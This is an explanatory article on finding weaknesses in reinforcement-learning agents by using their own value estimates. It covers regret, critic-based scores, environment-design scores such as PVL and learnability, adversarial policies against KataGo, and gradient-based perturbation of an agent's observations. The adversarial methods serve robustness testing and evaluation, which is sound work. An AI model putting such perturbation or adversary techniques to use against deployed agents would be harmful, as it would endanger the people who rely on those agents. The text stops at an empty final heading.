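# Using an agent's own value estimates to locate its weaknesses

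## What a value estimate is and what counts as a weakness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Engineers have used it to build programs that play board and video games, control simulated cars and walking robots, and write text. Many of these agents have two learned parts. One chooses what to do next, and the other predicts how much reward will follow.

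Testers also use an agent's predictions of future reward to look for its weaknesses. The prediction often drops shortly before the agent crashes a simulated car, so a tester who can read it can search for the situations where it drops furthest, without having to crash the car. How much this search finds depends on how accurate the prediction is, and the agent learns the prediction in the same training as the behaviour being tested.

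### States, returns and the critic

Suppose an agent drives a car in a racing simulator. At each step it receives a state s, which holds the car's position and speed and the shape of the road ahead. It then picks an action a, which sets the wheel, throttle and brake. The simulator moves the car and returns a reward r, which is positive for progress and negative for hitting a wall. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to pick actions.

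The return G is the total reward from some moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) used 0.95 for its Atari video game agents. At that setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.6 per cent of its undiscounted value, so even a certain crash into a wall that far ahead hardly affects the total.

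A return belongs to one run, and a second run from the same state may turn out differently. The value of a state is the average over such runs, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains:

V^π(s) = the expected return from s when the agent follows π

Q^π(s,a) = the expected return from s when the agent first takes action a and then follows π

A state's value is the average of the values of the actions available in it, weighted by how often the policy picks each one. If braking before a bend is worth 0.9, accelerating is worth 0.2, and the agent does each half the time, the state is worth 0.55.

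These values aren't known in advance, so the agent learns to approximate them with a network called the critic. The critic's outputs, written V(s) and Q(s,a) without the π, are the value estimates. After each step, a common training method compares V(s) with the reward received plus γ times the estimate for the next state, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference.

The critic usually trains alongside the policy and may share most of its network. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) attacked simulated football players in which one final layer fed both the choice of action and the value estimate. The critic and policy also tend to receive the same observations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that observation faults such as stale readings or a missing variable are hard to notice because the network still trains. If a driving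 agent's observations leave out road grip, its steering and its value estimate can both be wrong on the same wet bend.

Two other learned models can supply such estimates. A world model predicts what the agent will observe after each action, so a tester can simulate a possible sequence of events without running the simulator itself. A reward model learns from human preferences to score a language model's answers, which gives the tester a number to guide the search when the task has no built-in score.

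### Regret

Some states have a low value because any player would lose from them, so a low value alone does not show that the agent has a weakness. A car doing 200 kilometres an hour one metre from a wall will hit it whichever agent is driving, so we learn nothing about the agent from the crash.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, met this problem when they generated mazes to train agents in. A generator that simply minimised the agent's return had every incentive to wall off the goal, and it did so. They scored mazes by regret instead, the best achievable return minus the return the agent actually gets:

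regret(s) = V⋆(s) − V^π(s)

Here V⋆(s) is the highest value that any policy could achieve from s. In a maze with no way through, both terms are equally low, so the regret is zero.

*Debugging a Policy*, by Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, reaches the same definition from software testing. It calls a state a "bug" when another policy would do better from there, and points out that earlier work checked only whether a failure occurred, not whether the agent could have avoided it. Tests of automated driving still have this problem. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that most methods for generating critical scenarios produce some that the tested vehicle could not possibly handle.

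Regret at a state covers everything that happens afterwards, so the action the agent takes there may be faultless even when the regret is high. Steinmetz and colleagues give a small example that can be described as a road map. Two junctions each have an exit to the goal, and a road connects them. The policy takes the connecting road at both junctions. Either choice alone would be harmless, because the car could exit at the other junction, but together they send it back and forth forever. The definition doesn't identify which decision is at fault, so finding it is a separate problem.

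The tester also has to decide what to count as return. A critic predicts the reward used in training. If that reward mixes speed with safety, a low estimate may only mean that the critic expects a slow lap.

V⋆ is hard to compute because doing so means solving the task perfectly, and people train agents mostly on tasks that nobody can solve that way. Steinmetz and colleagues asked whether easily computed bounds on V⋆ would be enough to identify weaknesses, and concluded that they mostly would not, because to confirm a weakness from bounds, the tester must in effect produce a policy that does better than the agent. If another policy gets 0.7 where the agent gets 0.3, the agent's regret is at least 0.4, but if the other policy gets 0.2, the tester can't tell from that whether the agent has a weakness.

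*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds such a rival by training a second agent on the logs of the first agent's test runs. Across five simulated control tasks, the second agent beat the first in an average of 2,518 cases per task. The paper counts a win by any margin, so this figure is the number of cases with some regret and gives little indication of how large the regret was.

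Road safety rules compare an automated driving system with a model driver. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, use a careful driver model from the Japanese car industry, which takes 0.4 seconds to judge a risk and 0.75 seconds to apply the brake. A collision counts against the system if this driver would have avoided it. The model only brakes, so a crash that a swerve would have prevented can be classed as unavoidable. The choice of driver matters a good deal. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) found that fewer accidents count as unpreventable when the model driver anticipates danger and slows down early. The global regulation that a United Nations forum approved in June 2026 uses a competent human driver as its standard, according to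 UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). That standard is a practical stand-in for V⋆ and is probably some way below it.

Some regret does not reflect a weakness in the agent, because no amount of training can remove it. For example, an agent that cannot see ice will always show regret on icy bends when compared with a driver who knows where the ice is and brakes in time. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes this kind of regret, which can come from chance or hidden information. A fair test compares the agent with another that has no more information than it does.

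### Four states

Suppose the reward is 1 for finishing the lap and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so every value is a probability of finishing. The four states below are made up.

| State | Critic's estimate V | True return V^π | Best achievable return V⋆ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

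In state A, the car is already sliding towards the wall and misses it only one time in five, whoever is driving, so the low odds are not a weakness of the agent. State B is a hairpin that the agent takes badly, which is a weakness. The car often crashed there in training, and the critic's estimate for this state is correct.

C is a bend with a shape the agent rarely saw in training. The agent crashes there nine times in ten, yet its estimate is 0.95, which would be too high even for a perfect driver. Real agents get into states like this too. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found that the Go program KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent until about a move before a decisive capture. D is a narrow tunnel that the agent drives through as well as anyone could, so the low estimate is a false alarm.

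A tester who starts with the lowest value estimates tries A and D first, in either order, then B, then C. The tester therefore checks two states with no regret before reaching the lesser weakness, B, and then the worst, C. Ranking by regret would put C first.

Would it help to know V⋆? Only in part. Regret splits into two pieces:

V⋆ − V^π = (V⋆ − V) + (V − V^π)

The first term is the regret calculated from the critic's estimate, and the second is the amount by which the critic overestimates. The sum is 0.6 + 0 for B and −0.05 + 0.85 for C. A tester who knew V⋆ exactly but used the critic's estimate for V^π could drop A from the list. The false alarm D would then tie with B at 0.6, and C would still come last, at −0.05. C is a missed failure, meaning a real failure that the agent's own score ranks as safe. All of its regret is in the second term, so only measuring what the agent actually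 does from C can reveal it.

### Access and reliance

A self-derived search is guided by the tested agent's own critic, world model or reward model. Rupprecht and colleagues ran an early one. They trained a network to generate game screens, then adjusted the screens to raise or lower the agent's Q-values. One of their games was Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface for air. When they maximised the value of each action in turn, many of the screens showed the oxygen nearly gone. Going up is the only sensible move at that point, but maximising the value of every other action also produced such screens. They then watched the agent play and found that it died mainly from suffocation rather than collision.

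The Q-values in those screens were high, so they did not reveal a problem on their own. People who knew the game looked at the oxygen meter and saw that something was wrong. The search could find something close to state C because it used the value estimates to choose the screens and relied on people to judge them.

An independent adversary is a tester that judges what is bad for the agent without relying on the agent's own estimates. The careful driver model qualifies, as does a simple rule that a collision is a failure. A learned adversary is an independent adversary that trains against the agent and is rewarded according to how each episode actually ends. It may need a great many episodes, but a critic's mistaken estimate of 0.95 for C would not lead it to test C last.

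None of this depends on how much of the agent's network the tester can see. Casper and colleagues separated access to the network from reliance on its value estimate. They trained adversaries to beat 20 agents at simulated football. A control group saw only the pitch, while other adversaries could also read the target's value estimate and the probabilities of its next actions, the activations of its last layer, or all of these. Every adversary earned its reward from goals and from moving the ball upfield. The value estimate was therefore an input and not part of the reward, so an adversary could learn to ignore it when it was misleading.

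The adversaries that could read the activations played as well after 5 million steps as the control group did after 50 million. Those that saw only the value estimate and the action probabilities also did better than the control group, but by less. The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo had narrower access, since it could query the network but not read its weights. Like the others, it learned from actual games.

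A tester can also rely completely on the value estimate with little access to the critic, for example if they see only a single number for each state and sort the states by it. He and colleagues need no access to the critic and don't rely on its estimates. They train a rival agent on records of what the tested agent did, then compare the rewards the two agents collect in the environment to decide which is better.

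### What an estimate costs

Self-derived search is attractive mainly because it uses far fewer resources than running trials. An estimate takes one network evaluation, while a real trial takes a whole episode. An episode of a thousand steps requires a thousand network evaluations, plus the simulator's physics calculations between them. A trial on a real road also requires a car and a person to sit in it. The simulators in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) needed fairly little computation, but episodes still took far more than network evaluations, and random trials of a driving agent typically needed 2.7 hours to produce one crash.

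Estimates also vary by degrees. A good agent succeeds in most episodes, and a string of successes doesn't show a tester where to look next. But if the critic returns 0.7 for one bend and 0.6 for a slightly tighter one, the tester can try an even tighter one. Because the critic is a neural network, the tester can often compute directly which small change to the state would lower the estimate fastest.

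The tester then runs real trials from the states with the lowest estimates. Scoring 100,000 candidate states and testing the lowest hundred takes only a hundred episodes. States like A, B and D could be among that hundred, but a state like C, at 0.95, would not be.

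## Choosing a score from the agent's own critic

The simplest way to use a critic is to sort states by their value estimates. Many critics also estimate a separate value for every action, and the estimates change from step to step as the agent moves. A tester can combine these numbers into other scores, some of which could put state C, the bend where the agent crashes nine times in ten, closer to the top of the list.

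### Scores for a single state

A critic that outputs Q-values gives one number per action, so the tester has to combine them before looking for low-value states. The natural choice is the value of the best action, because if even that is low, the agent has no promising move. Rupprecht and colleagues, who searched for game screens with extreme Q-values, used a smooth version of the maximum so that they could follow its gradient:

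T⁻(q) = Σ qᵢe^(βqᵢ) / Σ e^(βqᵢ)

Here q₁, q₂ and so on are the Q-values of the available actions, and a larger β brings T⁻ closer to the highest of them. If braking has a Q-value of 0.9 and accelerating 0.2, T⁻ is 0.899 at β = 10. As β approaches 0, T⁻ falls to the plain average, 0.55.

The opposite score, T⁺, is a smooth minimum, so increasing it produces states in which even the worst action has a high estimate. These can include failures such as C, which also has a high estimate. But nearly every state the agent handles well has a high estimate too, so the score doesn't distinguish C from an empty straight.

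Subtracting T⁺ from T⁻ gives the spread between the best and worst actions, about 0.7 in the braking example. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, used a similar gap to pick out the moments when a robot's choice matters. They called a state critical if the best action beats the average action by more than a threshold t:

max Q(s,a) − mean Q(s,a) > t

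In the example the gap is 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35. They also tried a version that needs no critic and looks for states where the policy strongly prefers a few actions. This version works only if training has rewarded the agent for acting randomly when the choice hardly matters. Ordinary training can produce an agent that always picks one action in each state, which makes every state look critical.

A large gap marks a state as critical because a wrong action there would have serious consequences, but it doesn't show that the agent takes one. Huang and colleagues wanted people to read a list of critical states before trusting a robot. A reader might notice the car braking hard with plenty of room ahead, or taking the wrong action at a crossing. Red lights might also be missing from the list, which would suggest that the agent has not learned to stop for them.

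People have trouble noticing when an important state is missing from a set. Huang and colleagues showed some of their 72 participants a set of critical states from the game Pong with one important state left out. These participants' trust in the player was not significantly lower than that of participants who saw a correct set, but including a wrong action in the set lowered all three trust ratings.

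In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) measured how well such gaps reflect real consequences. They defined the true criticality of a moment as the average return the agent loses if its next n actions are random. To estimate it, they saved the simulator's state at that moment, replayed from there many times with random actions, and compared the results with the original run. This is slow, so in practice a tester would use a quick substitute, such as the difference in estimated value between the best and worst actions.

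The substitute is unreliable. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a short account of the same method, plots it against true criticality over 1,000 episodes at a time and finds a noisy relationship. Grushin and colleagues also point out that the usual test of these scores misses dangerous moments that scored low. The test disturbs the agent only at high-scoring moments and checks that its return falls, so it can catch only false alarms.

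They addressed this by converting the score into a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can take before its chance of losing more than a set amount reaches 5 per cent. For an agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, 47 per cent of losses came at the moments with the lowest 5 per cent of margins. That is about nine times what a random 5 per cent of moments would contain, a good result for a score that is easy to compute, but more than half of the losses still came at moments with larger margins.

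The temporal-difference error compares the critic's estimate with what happens one step later:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and δ is the same difference that the critic is trained to shrink. If the agent crashes on the step after C, then δ = 0 + 0 − 0.95 = −0.95, and C moves to the top of a list sorted by the most negative errors. It ranks there because the score includes a real outcome, which the tester can get only by first running the agent through C.

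A single large error may be luck. In state A, where the car is already sliding and the estimate of 0.2 is correct, a lucky escape gives an error of +0.8 and a crash gives −0.2. Over many runs, these errors average to zero. They also average to zero at hairpin B, where the estimate is correct but the agent's regret is 0.6. The average error therefore reveals mistakes in the critic, but not weaknesses that the critic predicts accurately.

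Disagreement between critics can reveal some mistakes without a trial. *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (2020) trains several critics on records of one agent's experience, draws random goals, and measures the standard deviation of the critics' estimates for each goal. The agent then practises on the goals with the largest disagreement, which tend to be at the edge of what it can do.

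A tester could use the same measure to look for failures. C has an unfamiliar shape, so three critics that started from different random weights might estimate its value at 0.95, 0.6 and 0.2. Their standard deviation is 0.31, which would make C stand out. The measure may miss the wet bend where the agent can't observe road grip, because every critic trains on the same incomplete observations and all of them may converge on the same wrong value.

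### Generating states that fit a score

A score can rank states the tester already has, but the worst ones may not be among them. Rupprecht and colleagues constructed new states instead. They began by recording 10,000 frames of the agent's play, with one action in ten chosen at random for variety. On these frames they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each frame into a short code and then rebuilds the frame from the code. Its training loss had three parts:

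L(s) = L_p(s) + 0.001 L_a(s) + 0.0001 KL

L_p is the difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. An ordinary autoencoder tends to lose the ball in Pong, because the ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely changes the total error. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore gave more weight to pixels that strongly affect the agent's choice of action. L_a is the difference between the agent's outputs on the two frames, so minimizing it makes the agent respond to the rebuilt frame nearly as it does to the original. The KL term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random code drawn from it also produces a plausible frame.

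The search then starts from a random code x and adjusts it to minimise

E(x) = T(x) + c R(x)

T is the target, for instance the T⁻ score of the frame that x produces. R penalises codes that are far from the standard distribution, and c sets the size of the penalty. The gradient runs from the Q-values back through the agent and the generator to the code, which is the only part that changes.

They also tried optimising the pixels directly, but this produced images with extreme Q-values that looked nothing like the game. Searching over codes keeps the images recognisable, which matters when a person has to judge them. Attacks that make small changes to a real observation also use gradients with respect to the pixels, but for a different purpose.

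The generator works better in some games than in others. To test it, Rupprecht and colleagues let the agent play while seeing only rebuilt frames. In Pong, the agent scored 14, the same as with the real screen, but only −8 with frames from an ordinary autoencoder. In Q*bert, its score fell from 64 with the real screen to 31 with the generator's frames. The rebuilt Q*bert frames evidently lack something the agent needs, so an odd response to a generated Q*bert frame could come from a flaw in the generator rather than in the agent.

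They applied the method to 50 Atari games. The low-value frames included a submarine about to be lost in *Seaquest*, but also a harmless scene from another game with no points left to score. Scoring frames by the spread in value between actions picked out clearer decisions. In *Name This Game*, where a diver needs air, it produced frames of the diver near the air pipe, and in *Kung Fu Master*, frames of enemies closing in from both sides.

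Rupprecht and colleagues trained an agent in a driving simulator to go fast while avoiding pedestrians, then generated frames that raised the value the agent assigned to braking. Most of the frames contained cars or people, which are good reasons to brake. One showed an empty road, and they took this as a sign that the agent brakes needlessly.

A second driving agent was trained among careful pedestrians, who crossed at traffic lights or when no car was coming. The frames with the lowest value estimates contained other cars, red lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that the agent had not learned how serious such a collision is. They tested it in a version of the simulator where people crossed while looking at their phones, and the agent ran them over.

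As with the Seaquest oxygen screens, a person had to know what to expect, since only someone who expected pedestrians would see their absence as significant. Running the agent confirmed the pedestrian failure, but the evidence for the needless braking was the generated frame itself.

The pedestrian case is the most instructive, because the tester found the failure by noticing that the search had produced no collisions with pedestrians. But those frames may have been missing only because the generator was bad at drawing a pedestrian in front of the car, since it had learned from frames in which pedestrians kept out of the way. It could produce new scenes, and 73 per cent of its driving frames differed from the nearest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels, but that doesn't show that it could produce a scene like that. The later trial confirmed that the agent was dangerous but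 didn't establish why the frames were missing.

### Critical states in a highway stress test

In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) tested whether the gap between Q-values could guide an automatic search for crashes. They used adaptive stress testing, in which a search algorithm controls the tested system's surroundings and earns reward for making the system fail. The tested car drove on a simulated three-lane highway with 40 other vehicles. The algorithm could make each of the eight nearest vehicles change lane, brake, accelerate or carry on.

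The algorithm received a reward at each step before a crash. In one version, the reward was the critical-state gap, max Q − mean Q, from the tested car's own critic. In the baseline, it depended on the distance to the car ahead. Du and Driggs-Campbell then measured what share of the steps before the crashes were unsafe under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe driving. The critic's score raised this share only slightly over the baseline.

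They explain the poor result with two traffic situations. Suppose the tested car follows another at a safe distance, with cars on both sides. Holding its speed is safe, but changing lane or accelerating would cause a crash. The gap is therefore large, even though the car is driving well. Now suppose a crash is seconds away and unavoidable. Every action has about the same low value, so the gap is close to zero and the search gets almost no reward for reaching that situation.

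The second situation would still have a low V, so a tester could partly repair the score by combining the two. Du and Driggs-Campbell instead asked people to label states as dangerous or safe and trained a classifier on the labels. The classifier took in the tested car's action and observation and the actions of the surrounding cars. They ran it several times on each state to get an average danger score μ and a variance σ², and then rewarded the search with

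(1 − σ²)βμ + σ²h(s)

Here β is an adjustable weight and h(s) is the old distance rule. When the classifier's outputs vary a lot, the distance rule counts for more.

With this reward, the median share of unsafe steps rose from 21 to 32 per cent in one of the two starting situations tested. The baseline search also found crashes, so the improvement is in the quality of the failures. It came from replacing the agent's estimate with human judgement of the whole scene, which made the search an adversary independent of the agent's own estimates. People had to do the labelling, and the classifier is limited by how well they judge danger.

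### Stand-ins for regret over a whole environment

A tester often wants to choose a whole maze or race track rather than a single state. Researchers have studied this choice most closely in unsupervised environment design, where a program picks the environments, or levels, on which an agent trains. Many of these programs are designed to pick levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. The best achievable return is rarely known, so they use scores built from the critic instead.

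The most common is positive value loss, or PVL. For an episode of n steps it is

PVL = (1/n) Σₜ max( Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ , 0 )

The inner sum adds the temporal-difference errors from step t onwards, and λ, between 0 and 1, gives later errors less weight. A positive total means the agent did better than its critic predicted. PVL sets negative totals to zero and averages the results over the episode. The idea is that an agent that has just exceeded its own estimate has room to improve.

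Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, uses the best return that the agent has ever achieved on the level, R_max:

MaxMC = (1/n) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

R_max replaces the best achievable return, and V(sₜ) replaces the agent's actual return. If the agent has never finished a level, R_max is zero, so a level that a better player could easily finish looks the same as one that nobody can finish.

Both scores depend on the critic being right. To see how much, we can treat each of the four made-up driving states as a level with a single decision and assume the agent has finished each at least once, so R_max is 1. MaxMC is then 1 − V, and PVL averages to the true chance of finishing multiplied by 1 − V.

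| State | Critic's estimate V | True chance of finishing | Regret | MaxMC | Average PVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Both scores put C last, although it has the most regret. PVL puts the false alarm, D, first by a wide margin. PVL counts the critic's errors as regret when the critic underestimates returns, but sets them to zero when it overestimates returns.

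Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (*No Regrets*, 2024) checked whether this kind of error matters in practice. Their main test used JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot with a range sensor must reach a goal across a cluttered room. They took an agent that had trained on high-MaxMC levels and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from never solved to always solved. They ran the agent on all these levels again and compared each level's scores with its success rate.

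MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, even though regret falls as success rises on solvable levels. PVL was somewhat better at identifying levels that the agent solved only some of the time, but it was so noisy that many fully mastered levels scored just as high. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic is the source of the problem, because the robot's sensor covers only part of the room, which makes it hard to estimate how well a run will go.

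During training, these scores also selected levels that the agent usually solved. Prioritised Level Replay keeps high-scoring random levels for further practice, and the agent solved the levels in its store 84 or 85 per cent of the time on average, depending on the score. For ACCEL, which also makes small changes to high-scoring levels, the average was 94 to 97 per cent. A tester looking for failures in either store would therefore mostly see successes.

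Regret can work well as a score when it is estimated accurately. Rutherford and colleagues also trained an agent on levels with a high failure rate, after removing every level that had no solution. For the remaining levels, the failure rate is close to the true regret, and this agent did about as well as the best in the study. When they left the unsolvable levels in, the same score did badly because it favoured those levels. They could filter levels in JaxNav because a program can check whether a path to the goal exists. Few real tasks have such a check, so the usual alternative is to find an outside policy that does better than the agent.

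### Learnability

As a replacement, Rutherford and colleagues used a score that needs no critic. They run the agent on a level several times, measure its success rate p, and compute the level's learnability:

learnability = p(1 − p)

They read p as the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p as the room left for improvement. The product p(1 − p) is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.0475 at a success rate of 0.95 and to zero at a rate of 0 or 1. The product is also the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is.

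Rutherford and colleagues' training method samples thousands of random levels, runs the agent on each, and keeps the ones with the highest learnability. In JaxNav, the chosen levels had an average success rate of 0.59 and an average learnability of 0.22. Levels chosen by PVL or MaxMC had an average learnability of 0.01 or 0.02. The researchers sampled 10,000 solvable levels and compared the finished agents, each on the levels where it did worst. The agent trained on learnable levels beat those trained with PVL and MaxMC.

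The extra runs add little time when the simulator is fast. In a simple maze environment, finding learnable levels took 2.2 seconds of a 37.9-second training cycle, because the simulator could run up to 25,000 levels in parallel. At that speed, there is much less reason to use a critic's estimate instead. The estimate would be more useful with a slow simulator or a real car, where the extra runs would take longer.

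In the table above, PVL equals learnability, p(1 − p), for A (0.16) and B (0.21) because the critic's estimate equals p. The two scores differ for C and D, where the critic is wrong, which fits the explanation that poor value estimates spoil PVL. The difference also shows why it is risky to estimate p from the critic to save time. Rutherford and colleagues mention an earlier method that does this. For C, it would give 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, when the true learnability is 0.09.

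Learnability is better for choosing training levels than for finding weaknesses. It gives zero to a level that the agent always fails, which makes sense for training because the agent learns little from such a level. But if the level is solvable, always failing it is the worst kind of weakness. The formula also gives the same score, 0.0475, to a level that the agent solves 5 per cent of the time and to one that it solves 95 per cent of the time. With only ten runs, a level with a true success rate of 5 per cent may even score zero, because the agent has about a 60 per cent chance of failing every run.

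A tester who has measured p can sort the four states by 1 − p and then work out which failures were avoidable. This ranks C first, at 0.9, and A second, at 0.8, even though nobody could drive better from A.

The formula also assumes that each run ends in success or failure. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* extends it to tasks with graded rewards by using the variance of the return. This extension requires a deterministic environment, because chance can make returns vary a great deal even when the agent plays perfectly.

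### Adding errors in predicting the environment

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, kept the critic and tried to correct PVL. They split the regret of an action into an error in the value estimate, a difference in immediate reward, and a difference in what the agent can expect afterwards. PVL deals only with the value estimate. What the agent can expect afterwards also depends on where its actions lead, so they trained a second network to predict the next state and added its average error, ATPL, to the score:

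estimated regret = PVL + α ATPL

The weight α is 1 in their maze experiments. They combined this with a measure called co-learnability, which favours levels where practice seems to reduce the estimated regret on other levels.

After 10,000 training updates, the agent trained with TRACED solved 66 per cent of attempts on 12 unfamiliar mazes, compared with 54 per cent for ACCEL, the method TRACED builds on. ACCEL reached 60 per cent after twice as many updates. TRACED's extra network and bookkeeping made training about 6 per cent slower. In the multi-robot version of JaxNav, TRACED did about as well as training on learnable levels, without needing separate runs to measure success rates. That comparison used three training runs per method and about a fifth of the usual number of updates.

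It is harder to say how much of this comes from the prediction error. In one experiment, the solved rate was 65 per cent with the prediction error alone, 40 with co-learnability alone and 70 with both. Another experiment removed each part in turn by setting its weight to zero. This should be equivalent, but the order reversed, with 60 per cent solved without the prediction error and 50 without co-learnability. Because results vary this much between batches of training runs, they support the combined method better than they support either part. Raising the weight α to 100 cut the solved rate to 7 per cent.

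Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. It assumes that similar states have similar values, with a fixed limit on how fast the value can change between them, and that the prediction error is large whenever the predicted state is far from the real one. Then the part of the regret that comes from mispredicting the environment is at most a constant times ATPL. They conclude that adding ATPL with α equal to that constant reduces the estimate's worst-case error.

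The first assumption is doubtful for driving, because a few centimetres can separate a clean pass from a collision. The limit also doesn't fully support the conclusion. If the limit is 0.5 but mispredictions contribute nothing to the regret, adding the full 0.5 makes the estimate worse. The constant is unknown, and Cho and colleagues chose α by trying a few values.

ATPL appeals to testers because it doesn't use the value estimate. On the unfamiliar bend at C, the second network may predict the car's path badly even though the critic's estimate is 0.95. But it would predict harmless blowing leaves just as badly. ATPL also compares the network's prediction with the real next state, so, like PVL, it can score a level only after the agent has driven it.

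| Score | What it finds | What it overlooks | Needs real runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low V, or low best Q | States where the critic predicts failure | Failures with a high estimate; it also includes hopeless states | No |
| High V, or high worst Q | Overestimated states, mixed with many good ones | Failures the critic predicts | No |
| Gap between Q-values | Moments when a wrong action is costly | Crashes that no action can now prevent; dangers missing from the Q-values | No |
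| Temporal-difference error | States where the critic is wrong | Weaknesses the critic predicts accurately | Yes |
| Disagreement among critics | Unfamiliar states | Mistakes that all the critics share | No, but it needs extra critics |
| PVL | Levels where the agent beats its estimate | Failures with a high estimate | Yes |
| MaxMC | Levels where the estimate is below the agent's best result | Levels the agent has never solved; failures with a high estimate | Yes |
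| Learnability | Levels the agent solves about half the time | Levels the agent always fails | Yes, several per level |
| PVL + α ATPL | The same levels as PVL, and those that behave unexpectedly | Overestimated levels that behave as predicted | Yes |

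## Perturbing observations with the critic's gradient

A critic can also help a tester find which small error in an agent's observations, within some realistic limit, would do the most harm. Real sensors make such errors. For example, if a car's satellite receiver reports a position 30 centimetres to the left of the true one, the agent steers as if the car were there and may scrape a wall.

Rupprecht and colleagues used the critic's gradient to generate new game screens for people to judge. Here the tester feeds the altered observation to a running agent and measures the reward it then collects. The tester uses the critic only to choose the alteration. A poor choice may lead the tester to miss a harmful error, but any fall in reward still comes from the agent's real behaviour.

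### The setting and the search

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this setting a formal definition. At each step the environment is in a true state s. An adversary shows the agent an altered version ŝ, which it must pick from a set B(s) of permitted alternatives. The agent acts on ŝ, and the environment then moves on from s. The adversary can't change s directly, unlike an opponent in a shared game, whose moves alter the game itself. In the experiments, B(s) contains every observation whose components all lie within ε of the true ones:

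B(s) = {ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every i}

For simulated bodies, they rescaled each measurement by how much it usually varies, so an ε of 0.05 allows an error of about a twentieth of that variation.

The critic-based search treats each step separately. It looks for the permitted observation that leads the agent to the action with the lowest value in the true state:

minimise Q(s, π(ŝ)) over ŝ in B(s)

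Here π(ŝ) is the action that the agent takes on seeing ŝ. Since s stays the same, ŝ can affect the value only by changing the action, and the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

∇Q = ∂Q/∂a · ∂π/∂ŝ

The critic supplies ∂Q/∂a, the effect of the action on the value. The policy network supplies ∂π/∂ŝ, the effect of the observation on the action. The tester starts at ŝ = s and takes K small steps that lower the value:

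ŝ ← ŝ − (ε/K) sign(∇Q)

Each component moves by at most ε/K per step, so none ends up more than ε from its true value. The search evaluates both networks a few times before each action and needs no trial episodes.

### Which state to evaluate

In 2018, Pattanaik and colleagues published a search of this kind that followed the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)). This gradient includes an extra term, ∂Q/∂s, which measures how the value would change if the environment really were in state ŝ. They chose among points along the gradient's direction by their value at the true state, but the extra term made the direction partly wrong. Zhang and colleagues removed the term and found that the search worked better.

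A made-up example shows why this matters. A car approaches a red light, and the tester can alter the camera image in two ways.

| What the image looks like to the agent | Agent's action | Value if the image were true, Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) | Value in the true state, Q(s, π(ŝ)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, dry road (unaltered) | Brake | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Green light, dry road | Drive on | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Red light, icy road | Brake | 0.6 | 0.9 |

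A search that minimises the value at the altered observation picks the icy road. The agent brakes, as it should, and nothing happens. A search that minimises the value of the agent's action in the true state picks the green light, and the agent drives through the junction.

### Why the agent's critic can mislead the search

With a perfect Q, the corrected search would find the worst single action that the permitted errors can cause. A trained critic, however, may be wrong about which actions are bad. Even if its estimates are good, its gradients can be unusable, because training adjusts the critic's values at the actions the agent took and doesn't directly constrain the slope between them. Suppose a critic is never off by more than 0.01, but its error swings from +0.01 to −0.01 over a thousandth of the action's range. The error alone produces a slope of 20 at that point, much larger than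 a true slope of 1. A tester could still sort states by this critic's estimates, but following its gradient would lead in a more or less random direction.

Zhang and colleagues also object that the critic is used only during training, not when the finished agent runs. Two agents with identical policies but different critics would get different robustness scores, although they would behave identically in any real test.

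Many agents don't have a Q. For example, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method, learns only V. The usual workaround is to search for the permitted observation with the lowest V(ŝ), but this makes the mistake in the traffic-light example. V(ŝ) is the value of actually being in ŝ, so the search finds observations that look like bad states, and the agent's response to them may be harmless in the true state.

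### Two replacements

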